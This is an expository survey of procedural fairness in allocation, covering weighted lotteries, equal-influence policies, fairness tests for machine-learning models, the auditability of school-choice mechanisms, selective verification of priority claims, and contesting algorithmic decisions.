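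Suppose one centre has patients 1 and 2, ranked in that order, and kidneys *a* and *b*. A second centre has patient 3 and kidney *c*. Patients 1 and 2 both want *c* most, and patient 3 wants *a*. Leaving every kidney where it is would be unfair, because patients 1 and 3 would rather swap. After the swap, patient 2 gets *b* and never had a chance of getting *c*.

Cheng and Feng prove that this kind of fairness and strategy-proofness are independent, so a mechanism can have either without the other. A mechanism that makes the same allocation whatever people want gives nobody a reason to lie, but it blocks trades like the one above. They also construct a procedurally fair mechanism in which someone can gain by lying. Only one mechanism, top trading cycles, has both properties. Each patient points to the organ they want most, each organ points to the highest-ranked patient left in its centre,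 and everyone in a closed loop trades. The result is fair only if the rankings are, and Cheng and Feng take those as given. They note that New Orleans used the mechanism for school places in 2010 but later switched to deferred acceptance because of concerns about fairness.

### Lotteries and unequal need

Households applying to a housing agency rarely have exactly equal claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome to argue that the agency should often use chance anyway. In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to something when fairness gives a reason for them to have it, such as need, desert or merit. That claim does not disappear because somebody else's is stronger. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, handing it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery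 gives the loser a "surrogate satisfaction", a real chance of getting the kidney. Broome adds that if equal claims require equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance. He therefore favours a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim.

Jain and colleagues state this as two conditions. At every draw, a person with a stronger claim must have a higher probability of winning than a person with a weaker one, and anyone with a claim must have a probability above zero. Choosing the highest scores breaks the second condition because it leaves some claimants with no chance, and an equal lottery breaks the first because it gives strong and weak claims the same chance. One rule that meets both sets each person's chance at their claim divided by the total of all the claims still in the draw. If three households have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,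 those are also their chances of getting the first flat. If the first household wins it, the other two have chances of 75% and 25% of getting a second.

Jain and colleagues argue that machine learning strengthens the case for lotteries in two ways. First, scores are uncertain, and an agency that always serves the people with the highest scores ignores that uncertainty. Second, organisations that use the same software may all reject the same people. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use one vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring tools, so an applicant whom a shared model underrates could be rejected by every company that uses it. Separate lotteries would make that less likely. Jain and colleagues would not extend the idea to criminal trials, where each case is judged separately and defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals.

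The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when needs differ greatly. In his example, one person needs a medicine to survive and another needs it only to save a finger. A weighted lottery might give the medicine to the second person. This risk grows with the number of weak claims. If one household has a claim of 0.9 and thirty others have claims of 0.1 each, the first household has only a 23% chance of getting a single flat. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) similarly notes that people may find lotteries ethically or politically unacceptable when some needs are far more acute than others.

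Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. The agency serves the people with the strongest claims, turns away those with the weakest and holds a weighted draw for those in between. The researchers tested this on 2003 records of unemployed people in Switzerland. They used a model to predict who would be out of work for at least a year, and treated those people as having the strongest claim to training or help with job searches. When places for a quarter of the people went to those with the highest scores, 63.3% of those chosen did remain unemployed that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Giving half the places to the top eighth and filling the rest by lottery from the next quarter lowered the 63.3% figure by only 0.8%.

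They also tried using disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery. They trained 11 models on different halves of the data, gave places to people whom every model put in the top quarter, and weighted everyone else's chances by how many models put them there. For one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery with a loss of just 0.2 percentage points. In a separate simulation with at least three decision-makers, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker fell by more than 20% under a partial lottery that reduced expected utility by 2%.

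The Swiss lottery reduced efficiency only slightly, partly because the scores were not very informative. Where a score separates people more sharply, drawing lots would reduce efficiency more, but there would also be less reason to do it. The test also counted a place as well used if it went to somebody who would otherwise have stayed unemployed, whether or not the training would have helped them.

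Some research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council, already use partial lotteries. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), a main practical reason is to spend less time deliberating over small differences in quality. But a lottery group with fixed score boundaries replaces the single large jump in the chance of selection at a cutoff with two smaller jumps, one at each boundary. In the Swiss test, an applicant just above the lottery group was certain to be selected, while one just inside it had roughly an even chance. The paper proposes a design in which a small change in score changes the probability of selection only slightly.

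Lotteries also depend on trust. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) mentions fears that officials fake affordable housing draws, and the possibility that losers will re-enter through relatives.

### Equal influence over a shared choice

People in a lottery have a chance of getting what they want, but they may have no say in the decision. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) defines procedural fairness as equal voice. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options and learns how good each one is. In the paper's version, every choice affects everyone in a group, and the members value the options differently. A policy sets the probability that the system chooses each option.

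Caiata and colleagues explain how procedural fairness differs from outcome fairness with an example of two children who both like the front seat of a car best, then the back right, then the back left. One child always sits in the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. They may be equally happy on average, but only the second child ever gets the front seat.

Their definition gives each of *N* people an equal share, 1/*N*, of the total probability. A policy is procedurally fair if it can result from everyone placing their whole share on their favourite option or dividing it among tied favourites. An organiser could achieve this by picking one person at random and choosing that person's favourite option.

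For policies that fall short, Caiata and colleagues calculate a score between 0 and 1. The score is the largest total probability they can credit to people's favourite options if each person is credited with at most 1/*N* and the credits for each option add up to no more than the probability the policy gives it. Their example has three people and two options. Suppose the people are volunteers choosing whether to hand out food on Saturday or Wednesday. Volunteers 1 and 2 want Saturday, volunteer 3 wants Wednesday, and each values their favourite day at 1 and the other at 0.

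If the policy gives each day a probability of one half, volunteer 1 can place a full third on Saturday, which leaves only a sixth for volunteer 2. Volunteer 3 can place a full third on Wednesday. The score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3, or 5/6. The table compares this policy with two others.

| Chance of Saturday | Chance of Wednesday | Utilities of volunteers 1, 2 and 3 | Total utility | Equal-influence score |
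|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

Only the top row gives equal influence, only the middle row gives equal utilities, and only the bottom row gives the highest total. Caiata and colleagues prove that such conflicts can occur in a group of any size. In some cases no policy gives both equal influence and the smallest possible inequality, and in some no policy gives both equal influence and the highest possible total.

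Maximising the product of utilities, the rule that gave housemate A the desk, does not guarantee equal influence either. In another of their examples, person 1 values the first option at 1 and the second at 0.99, while person 2 values them at 0 and 1. The product is highest when the system always chooses the second option, so person 1 never gets their favourite. Equal influence requires choosing each option half the time, which raises person 1's expected utility from 0.99 to 0.995 but lowers person 2's from 1 to 0.5.

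Many people would call that a bad trade, and person 1 might well agree. Caiata and colleagues reply that representation has value in itself, so they see the lost utility as a result of pursuing that objective, not as a defect. Their position is consistent, but their definition also prevents person 1 from giving up a share voluntarily. People in real meetings often use their voice to offer a compromise, which they cannot do under a rule that counts only first choices.

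The loss was much smaller in most of their simulations. Across 7,776 generated cases with two to ten people and two to ten options, equal-influence policies averaged 97% of the highest possible total utility and 0.98 out of 1 for equality. Policies that maximised total utility averaged 0.78 for equal influence, and those that minimised inequality averaged 0.67. In a test with the real rankings of 50 people over four options, equal influence achieved 90% of the highest total utility, but the policy with the highest total scored only 0.38 for equal influence. In both tests, the researchers assigned utilities to match people's rankings, so the results show how the definitions behave but cannot establish how much anybody would really lose.

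Caiata and colleagues compare their setting to a public good, since everyone experiences the same choice. The definition suits charities choosing a delivery day or a rule for sharing donations better than it suits an agency allocating flats. If 200 households compete for one flat, each household's favourite option is to get it. Equal influence then means a lottery in which each household has a 1 in 200 chance, which is again open to Hooker's objection about unequal need.

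### Acceptable inputs and similar reasoning

An applicant who suspects that a model judged her on the wrong grounds needs a test of the information it uses. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, proposed such a test in 2018. The researchers surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about which features were fair to use. A model's process fairness is the fraction of people who consider all of its features fair to use.

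For example, suppose that out of 100 people, 90 accept household size as a basis for ranking housing applicants, 80 accept rent arrears, and 75 accept both. A model that uses both features scores 0.75. Adding a feature cannot raise the score, and a rule that uses no features, such as an equal lottery, scores 1. Designers must therefore weigh the score against accuracy, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues provide a fast method for finding a good balance.

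Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that such surveys are costly, may give different answers in different populations, and ignore what a model does with its inputs. They require instead that a model reason in similar ways about similar people from different groups. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose 100 pairs of people who are as similar as possible, with one member of each pair from each group.
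2. Use an explanation method to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered each person's prediction. The default is SHAP, which works by changing the inputs and observing how the prediction responds.
3. Compare the two groups' sets of explanations and calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model reasoned about both groups in the same way.
4. Count the model as procedurally fair if the p-value is above 0.05.

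Wang and colleagues applied the test to models trained on the COMPAS data, with race among the inputs. The share of defendants predicted to reoffend differed by an average of 24 percentage points between Black defendants and others, which is unfair by a common measure of outcomes. But the average p-value was 0.62, so the test found no clear difference in reasoning between the two groups. Wang and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the feature-based definition, because the models used race without showing a clear bias against either group.

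Someone who thinks race has no place in predicting crime can object to its use however little weight the model gives it. The two definitions address different complaints. A model that ranked housing applicants by the length of their surnames could pass the test of similar reasoning, but few people would accept the input. A model could also use only inputs that everyone accepts and still fail that test by giving rent arrears more weight for one group than for another.

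The test of similar reasoning also has statistical limits. A high p-value means the test failed to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. When Wang and colleagues used too few pairs, the test missed unfairness they had built into models. Small datasets cause the opposite error, because the pairs are not similar enough and differences in how the model treats them can be justified. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 records, a model they had designed to be fair scored only 0.53, compared with values close to 1 on the other datasets. They recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 records, which a small housing charity may not have. They also built their "fair" models from features with little correlation to sex or race, and so relied on the feature-based assumption they criticise.

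Similar reasoning can still produce lopsided results when places are scarce. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, consider a predictor that has better information about one group. Its scores for that group are more spread out, so that group has more of the very high scores. In their simulation, with places for 1% of the population, the better-documented group got a large majority of them. Correcting the outcome directly can reverse the imbalance. If an agency requires that people who need a place have the same chance of getting one in both groups, it may have to give most of the places to the group it knows less about, because it cannot tell who in that group needs them.

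### Leventhal's rules and the missing appeal

Leventhal's six rules give a way to check how much of a fair procedure these definitions cover.

| Rule | What the definitions capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Equal chances for equal claims, and similar reasoning about similar people |
| Bias suppression | Honest random draws, and comparison of a model's reasoning across groups |
| Representativeness | Equal influence, mainly over shared choices |
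| Accuracy | No direct requirement, though weighted lotteries can allow for uncertain scores |
| Ethicality | Only whether people accept the features a model uses |
| Correctability | Nothing |

Consistency and bias suppression are the easiest to formalise because a researcher can check them by comparing people or groups. Accuracy is harder because it depends on facts outside the mechanism. Random serial dictatorship treats everyone equally even if the agency recorded half the preference lists incorrectly, and a weighted lottery gives a household too small a chance if its claim is understated.

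The definitions cover only part of ethicality. People may accept medical history as an input and still object to how the agency obtained it. Proving that a lottery gives people equal chances also does not settle whether it is decent to draw lots for shelter in winter.

None of these definitions covers correctability, because they all assess how a rule treats the information it receives. Suppose two hundred households should have entered a draw for forty flats, but a clerk accidentally left one out. The draw among the other 199 still satisfies every condition for equal chances. By the time the omitted household complains, the winners have moved in. The household lost a 20% chance of a flat, so giving it the next vacancy would be too generous, but an apology would be too little. The agency could give it an extra chance in the next draw, but that would reduce the chances of households not involved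 in the mistake.

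## What participants can verify about an allocation

A household that a clerk left out of the draw can ask for a remedy only if it learns of the mistake. An agency may publish its rule and announce its results, but people still have to trust that the results came from the rule. How much trust they need depends on whether the operator could depart from the rule without anyone noticing, given what participants can see. Economists have studied this mainly for school places, which many cities assign centrally. Several cities have given families reason to ask whether the rule was followed.

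In 2015, officials in Washington, D.C., approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the public-school lottery. After this became public, a new chancellor bypassed the same process in 2017 to place his daughter. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) discusses these favours alongside two computing errors. In Boston, a fault in a grading system affected more than 100 applicants to selective schools in 2019 and 2020. Some wrongly lost places, and others got places they were not eligible for. In Gothenburg, Sweden, a new system miscalculated the distance between homes and schools in 2020 and made nearly 450 wrong assignments.

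Finding some of these problems took luck or an inspector. A tutor discovered the Boston error after noticing that a pupil's grades did not match the official score. In Chicago, the school board's inspector general audited more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. According to the inspector general's report, quoted in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024), some principals did not know the rules and others knowingly broke them. One principal improperly admitted her four children, a niece and a nephew.

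### Four mechanisms and three applicants

How easily people can catch such departures depends partly on the mechanism. Suppose two schools, Hill and Lake, have one place each. Dina and Emil would accept either school, but Dina prefers Lake and Emil prefers Hill. Fay will accept only Lake. Hill gives priority to Dina, then Emil, then Fay, while Lake gives priority to Emil, then Fay, then Dina. Four common mechanisms would handle their applications as follows.

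1. Serial dictatorship. Applicants choose in an order that the agency announces. If the order is Fay, Dina, Emil, then Fay takes Lake, Dina takes Hill and nothing is left for Emil.
2. Immediate acceptance, often called the Boston mechanism. Each school first considers only the applicants who ranked it first, and admits them for good in order of priority. Second choices count only for places still open after that. Lake picks Fay over Dina, and Hill admits Emil. When Dina turns to Hill, it is full.
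3. Deferred acceptance. Lake provisionally holds Fay and rejects Dina, who applies to Hill and displaces Emil, who applies to Lake and displaces Fay.
4. Top trading cycles. Hill points to Dina, who has the highest priority there. She points to Lake, which points to Emil, who points to Hill. That closes the loop, so Dina and Emil trade priorities and each gets their first choice.

| Mechanism | Dina | Emil | Fay |
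|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship (Fay, Dina, Emil) | Hill | No place | Lake |
| Immediate acceptance | No place | Hill | Lake |
| Deferred acceptance | Hill | Lake | No place |
| Top trading cycles | Lake | Hill | No place |

Of the four mechanisms, only immediate acceptance is not strategy-proof. Dina would have got Hill if she had ranked it first. Boston dropped this mechanism in 2005, partly because it harmed families who did not understand that they could gain by ranking schools strategically. Deferred acceptance gives a stable result, meaning nobody loses a school they prefer to someone with lower priority there, but Dina and Emil would both rather swap places. Top trading cycles lets them swap, but it gives Dina a place for which Fay had higher priority.

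### A favour that nobody can detect

Suppose the agency announces deferred acceptance and tells each applicant only their own result. An official who knows Dina's and Emil's families quietly gives them their first choices. Dina gets Lake, which deferred acceptance could have produced if nobody else had applied there. Emil gets Hill, which it could have produced if Dina had listed only Lake and nobody else had wanted Hill. Fay gets nothing and can suppose that Emil, who outranks her at Lake, took the place. Each applicant has an innocent explanation for their result, so this is a safe deviation, a departure from the announced mechanism that no participant can detect from what they observe.

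Fay would have had no place either way, but Dina now has one at Lake, where Fay has higher priority. If the agency published the full list of results, Fay could tell that the official had not followed the announced rule, because no set of honest applications would lead deferred acceptance to give Dina a place at Lake while Fay had none. The person whose priority the official ignored has to see the list, since Dina and Emil could both still explain the results under the announced rule.

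Other favours do more harm. Suppose an agency is supposed to allocate flats by serial dictatorship but gives the last one to a friend far down the order. It can tell the household that should have received the flat that someone higher up took it. If people see only their own results, the household cannot prove that this is false.

### How many people must compare notes

Applicants can learn more by talking to each other. For each way an allocation could depart from a mechanism, Grigoryan and Möller find the smallest group of people who could prove the departure by pooling their preferences, priorities and results. The mechanism's auditability index is the size of that group for the departure that takes the most people to prove. In a shorter paper, *Auditability in School Choice* (2024), they prove that the index is two for both serial dictatorship and immediate acceptance, however many people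 apply.

Under immediate acceptance, for example, the correct result gives Hill to Emil. Suppose the agency gives it to Dina instead, as if she had ranked it first, and publishes the list. Emil sees that Dina got Hill, where she has higher priority than he does, and assumes it was her first choice. Dina knows it was her second, but as far as she can tell, Emil may have listed no school at all, so neither can object alone. If they compare their lists, they will see that Emil ranked Hill first and Dina did not, so he should have had it. The proof for both mechanisms relies on finding such a pair, made up of somebody who should have had a place and the person who got it.

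Deferred acceptance is at the other extreme. Take three schools with one place each. Gita wants Hill and then Lake, Hugo wants Lake and then Hill, and Ines wants Mill. Hill's order of priority is Hugo, Ines, Gita, and Lake's is Gita, Ines, Hugo. All three should get their first choice, but the agency sends Gita to Lake and Hugo to Hill. Even when Gita and Hugo meet and discover that each wants the other's place, they can't prove a mistake, because this allocation would be correct if Ines had applied to Hill first. She would have displaced Gita, Gita would then have displaced Hugo at Lake, and Hugo would have displaced Ines at Hill, leaving her with Mill. Gita and Hugo can't rule this out unless Ines tells them that she never applied to Hill.

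The same construction works for any number of applicants. In a district with 1,000 applicants, 999 could share everything they know and still be unable to rule out that the last one set off such a chain. Grigoryan and Möller show that publishing all the results, all the preferences and each school's lowest admitted score would not reduce the number of applicants who would have to share what they know, because applicants' priority scores would remain private.

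Top trading cycles has a similar weakness. An agency can cancel a loop of trades among many people and give each of them the place they had priority for. If one member of the loop is missing from the discussion, the others cannot rule out that this person did not want to trade. The index is therefore at least as large as the longest possible loop, and Grigoryan and Möller conclude that detecting some departures requires nearly full information.

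The index also shows how well a sample audit would work. An auditor who checks a random half of the files has roughly a one-in-four chance of drawing the two that expose a departure from serial dictatorship or immediate acceptance. With deferred acceptance, an auditor would miss some departures even with 99% of the files.

These figures need qualification. The worst case for deferred acceptance is a swap that leaves both Gita and Hugo worse off. A faulty program might make that swap, but a corrupt official would have little reason to. The index of two depends on the cooperation of people who may not want to give it. Dina, who has just received a place that belonged to Emil, has no reason to show him her list. A low index is therefore more useful to an auditor who can demand files than to a family that has to ask other families for information.

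### What one person can detect alone

Möller (2025), in *Transparent Matching Mechanisms*, asks what a single person could detect if the agency published everyone's priorities and results but kept their preferences private. A mechanism is transparent in this sense if it has no safe deviations, meaning departures from its rules that no participant could detect. Möller proves that among strategy-proof mechanisms that are either stable or efficient, only dictatorships are transparent. In a serial dictatorship, each person can work out from the published results what was left when their turn came and check that they got the option they most preferred. A sequential dictatorship, in which earlier people's choices can determine who goes next, is transparent for the same reason.

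Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles both allow some departures to go unnoticed unless they reduce to a dictatorship, but the kinds of departure differ. A departure from deferred acceptance goes unnoticed exactly when its result is also stable. In the swap of Gita and Hugo, for example, Gita sees that Hugo outranks her at Hill and Hugo sees that Gita outranks him at Lake, so neither has grounds for complaint. Without being noticed, the operator can choose a worse stable result than the one promised, but cannot give a place to a lower-priority applicant over a higher-priority one who wanted it. In Möller's account, announcing deferred acceptance amounts to a binding promise of stability.

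Announcing an efficient mechanism carries no such guarantee. Under top trading cycles, the agency could assign Dina to Hill and Emil to Lake even if both would rather swap, and each would assume that the other had not wanted to trade. Möller suggests that an authority might announce an efficient mechanism to attract applicants, then depart from it to balance schools by region, sex or income without saying so. A person can check a priority by comparing two names on a list, but can detect a missed trade only when both sides reveal what they wanted. When Boston chose deferred acceptance over top trading cycles in 2005, its committee complained of the "behind-the-scenes mechanized trading" in top trading cycles, and the theory supports that complaint when the results are public.

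### Counting only departures that benefit someone

Sirguiado and Xie are mainly concerned with favouritism, so they add the condition that at least one applicant does better than under the announced rule. A departure from the rule counts as a safe deviation only if it meets this condition and everyone can explain what they see. A mechanism with no safe deviations is credible.

The conclusion about deferred acceptance changes if everybody sees the whole assignment. Möller showed that any departure from the mechanism that goes unnoticed must then produce a stable assignment. Deferred acceptance already gives all applicants their best stable result, so any other stable assignment would leave some of them worse off and nobody better off. Whoever runs the mechanism therefore cannot secretly favour an applicant. This makes deferred acceptance credible with full disclosure, and it is the only stable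 mechanism that is.

Top trading cycles fails the same test. If Emil had listed only Hill, the mechanism would still give Lake to Dina and Hill to Emil. The agency could instead give Lake to Fay, who would otherwise have no place, give Hill to Dina, and leave Emil with nothing. Neither Emil nor Dina would detect this from the full published results. Emil would see that Dina had the highest priority at Hill and assume she had wanted it. Dina would see Fay at Lake and assume that Emil had not applied anywhere.

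| | Who has to notice | What they can see | Which departures count | Verdict on deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigoryan and Möller | A group that pools its information | The members' own preferences, priorities and results | All | Detection may take every applicant |
| Möller | One person | Everyone's priorities and results | All | Transparent only if it reduces to a serial dictatorship |
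| Sirguiado and Xie | One person | Everyone's priorities, and some or all of the results | Those that benefit someone | Credible if everyone sees all the results |

The three verdicts are consistent, as the swap of Gita and Hugo shows. Grigoryan and Möller count the swap as a deviation and find that all three applicants must share information to prove it. Möller also counts it, and concludes that deferred acceptance is not transparent because no applicant can prove the swap alone. Sirguiado and Xie don't count it because nobody gains from it. Their test suits the Washington cases, in which officials wanted to help particular children. It suits Gothenburg less well, because a programming error isn't intended to help anyone, and a family sent to the wrong school has been wronged whether or not another family benefited.

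The ranking of the mechanisms also depends on what the agency discloses. Sirguiado and Xie call one mechanism more credible than another if the second has a safe deviation in every case where the first does. Deferred acceptance is more credible than immediate acceptance whatever people see. It is also more credible than top trading cycles when people see everything, but less credible when they see only their own results. In the first example, top trading cycles gives Dina and Emil their first choices. The only other result that both could explain is the one from deferred acceptance, which is worse for both, so an official has no favour to offer. Under deferred acceptance, the official can offer them the swap described earlier.

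Sirguiado and Xie believe that most real systems are closer to disclosing only people's own results, and suggest that top trading cycles may then be the better choice. This should reassure families only a little, because a more credible mechanism allows safe deviations in fewer cases, and neither mechanism rules them out. If all schools rank applicants in the same order, both mechanisms become serial dictatorships, and the official with a friend and a spare flat can cheat under either one. The deviation that counts against deferred acceptance in the example is also fairly mild, since it helps two children and Fay loses only her priority. An agency worried about favouritism would probably gain more by disclosing more than by changing its mechanism.

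Lotteries make allocations harder to verify. Boston, New York, Washington and Beijing sort applicants into broad priority groups and break ties by lot. If each family knows only its own lottery number, it cannot tell even from a full list of results whether another family drew a better one, and deferred acceptance loses its credibility. Sirguiado and Xie recommend disclosing enough about the draw for families to check their results. Many systems also limit how many schools applicants may list, but this matters less because the rankings hold as long as applicants can list at least two.

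All these results assume that people know their own correct priority. The tutor in Boston could find the error by comparing the pupil's grades with the official score. A family in Gothenburg that saw only the final assignment could not have found the error without also seeing the distance the computer had used. Showing applicants their own recorded inputs sacrifices little privacy, and without those inputs a family may blame a wrong result on stronger competition.

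### The cost to privacy

The list that lets Fay check her result would also show other families who had priority over whom. School priority can depend on disability, low income or home address, and housing priority can depend on illness or violence. Grigoryan and Möller therefore treat their index as a measure of lost privacy. An auditor might need to reveal two people's reports to prove in court that an operator departed from serial dictatorship, and everyone's reports to prove a departure from deferred acceptance. Cryptographic methods can prove some results without exposing the inputs, but researchers have developed them mainly for auctions.

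Publishing cutoffs is a less demanding compromise. A school's cutoff is the lowest score among the applicants it admitted, or zero if it has places left. Möller shows that if applicants know the schools' capacities and their own scores and results, publishing cutoffs exposes any unstable departure from deferred acceptance. For example, an applicant rejected with 70 points by a school whose cutoff is 50 knows that something is wrong. By the argument above, any departure this check misses is stable and so benefits nobody. Where a lottery breaks ties, the cutoff can include the last successful lottery number. Hakimov and Raghavan have studied this kind of disclosure in the laboratory.

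The agency might lie about the cutoff. Suppose it admits a favoured child with 50 points instead of the applicant with 70, then announces a cutoff of 72. The favoured child's family can detect the lie, because their child has a place with a score below the cutoff, but they will keep quiet. If every other pupil at the school has at least 72 points, nobody else can tell. Cutoffs protect well against honest mistakes, but detecting favouritism requires an auditor who can compare the published figure with the school's register.

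*Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) proves that if a school fills places reserved for particular groups before its open ones, only one selection rule can be verified from the cutoffs. Disclosing results for just one group may not be enough to rule out favouritism. Some Chinese universities that gave places to artistically talented students had to publish the names of qualified candidates, yet complaints about favouritism persisted, and China ended the policy in 2024. Sirguiado and Xie show that when families see only their own result and those of the favoured group, reserving places for that group leaves less room for hidden favours than capping the number of places for everyone else. Reserving places also wastes fewer of them, because other students can take any that the favoured group doesn't fill.

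### Gaming and the checking of claims

When authorities publish the criteria for priority, applicants also learn which false claims would help them. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations in England that led councils to withdraw offers from families who had given false addresses. In Ahmedabad, India, officials cancelled admissions reserved for poor families after finding false income claims, and in Vienna some parents registered temporary addresses around the time of enrolment. A strategy-proof mechanism removes the incentive to lie about which school a family prefers, but it does not prevent false claims about address or income.

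One response is to design rules that nobody gains by gaming. Perez-Richet and Skreta find in *Fraudproof Nonmarket Allocation Mechanisms* that such rules increase fairness and trust but sacrifice some efficiency, so fewer places or benefits go where they would do the most good. Another is to keep the criteria vague, but then honest applicants could not check their own results. A third is to publish the criteria and verify applicants' claims, but this requires a lot of checking.

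Bansal and colleagues show that an agency using deferred acceptance can leave many claims unchecked and still reach the same result as if it had checked them all. It needs to check only pivotal claims, which are those whose truth the school's choice could depend on. Suppose a school has two places and ranks three pupils first, second and third before considering any claims. The first pupil claims a minor priority, the second claims nothing and the third claims a major priority. The first gets a place whether or not the claim is true, so nobody needs to check it. The third gets a place, displacing the second, only if the claim is true, so the agency does need to check that one.

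At each step of deferred acceptance, the school checks one pivotal claim, updates its information and repeats until no pivotal claims are left. In simulations with 1,000 pupils and 50 schools, checking every claim at the start took an average of 4,214 checks. Checking claims only once a pupil applied to the relevant school reduced that to about 1,577. Checking only pivotal claims, strongest first, took about 1,000, which is 76.3% fewer than checking every claim. Limiting checks to pivotal claims also helps protect privacy, since an agency need not ask for documents that cannot affect a decision.

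Running the match first and then checking only the pupils who got places took about 800 checks in the simulations, but it can miss a false claim that has already harmed other pupils. Suppose a pupil falsely claims priority at one school and displaces a second pupil. The second moves to another school and displaces a third, who then applies to the first school and, with a genuine and stronger claim, displaces the liar. The liar ends up without a place, so nobody checks the false claim. The other two pupils are left with each other's first choices, and checking their claims would find nothing wrong.

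Bansal and colleagues found that such cases were rare. They took 12,500 claims that were pivotal at some stage but were not part of a pupil's final placement, and made them false one at a time. Only 37 changed the final result, affecting an average of 4.2 pupils each. A small authority might reasonably accept that risk, provided it understands that a clean audit of admitted pupils does not prove the result was right.

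The model also assumes that every check is accurate. A pupil caught exaggerating a genuine priority loses it entirely, but a pupil with no priority loses nothing by inventing one. If checks were perfect, the lie would gain nothing either. Real checks sometimes fail, so a family with no genuine claim has a reason to invent one unless the authority adds a penalty.

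## Grounds for contesting an algorithmic decision

People who find that an agency has broken its own rule have an obvious complaint. Often, though, the software runs as announced and the people who lose out still think the decision is wrong. To win an appeal, they need a reason the agency would have to accept.

Suppose a city pays a grant to every household likely to lose its home within a year. Lena applies, but the city's software estimates her risk at 42%, and the city refuses because it pays only when the risk is above 50%. She could ask what would have to change for her to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse. Or she could ask for information that would help her show that the city should have paid her this time, which concerns contestability.

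### Recourse and contestability

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) treat recourse and contestation as counterparts in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Recourse assumes that the decision was right. A rejected borrower who pays off a debt changes the bank's decision, but she also becomes more likely to repay a new loan, which is what the bank cares about. A borrower who contests the decision claims that it was wrong because she would have repaid the loan.

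Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative, while contestation is adversarial. A company that helps an applicant find a mistake in its decision may lose trust or face a lawsuit. Advice on recourse also has to concern things the applicant can change, such as savings, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot easily change, such as race or age.

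Recourse makes more sense for loans and jobs than for help based on need, because an applicant may have to be worse off to qualify for that help. Lena, for example, might have got the grant if she had owed another two months' rent.

### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), to specify what Lena would have to prove.

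1. The normatively correct decision is the one the city would make if it knew the truth. Let *y* be 1 if Lena would lose her home without help, and 0 if she would keep it. Then *d\** = *y*.
2. The epistemically correct decision is the best the city can do with the facts it has chosen to consider, *x*, such as income and rent arrears. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a household with those facts loses its home, and let *τ* be the city's threshold. Then *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise.
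3. The actual decision depends on the model's estimate, *p̂*, and the recorded facts, *x̃*, and either may be wrong. Here *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

A decision is normatively contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) differs from *d\**, and epistemically contestable if it differs from *d*(*x*). A refusal can be contestable in one sense and not the other. If households with Lena's income and arrears really have a 42% risk of losing their homes, the city follows its own policy correctly when it refuses them all, so the refusals are not epistemically contestable. But 42 in every hundred of these households will lose their homes, and their refusals are normatively contestable.

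"Correct" here means only that a decision fits the city's own principles. Lena might argue that a 50% threshold is heartless, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside. They expect most disagreements to be settled through negotiation rather than in court, and a city will find it harder to dismiss an argument based on its own commitments.

### Why explaining the model is seldom enough

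Many researchers have hoped that people could find a model's mistakes by comparing an explanation of it with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on German credit records. One model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person if the request had been for 1,382. If two requests this similar deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but perhaps it should have rejected both.

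They make the point more generally with an invented lender that scores applicants from 0 to 1. An applicant's true chance of repaying equals the score, and the lender should accept anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model doubles scores below 0.5, and for higher scores it doubles the distance from 1. The table applies this model to six applicants.

| Score and true chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
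|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Accept | Reject |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Accept | Reject |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Accept | Accept |

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. A loan applicant rejected at 0.20 might learn that the lender would have accepted her at 0.26. She can reasonably object that such a small difference should not matter, but the lender's mistake was accepting people at 0.26 rather than rejecting her.

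LIME, another common method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's estimates for slightly altered versions of a person's data. In the formula for the applicant at 0.60, a higher score would lower the estimate, which makes no sense. The estimates are wrong, but everyone close to 0.60 still gets the correct decision.

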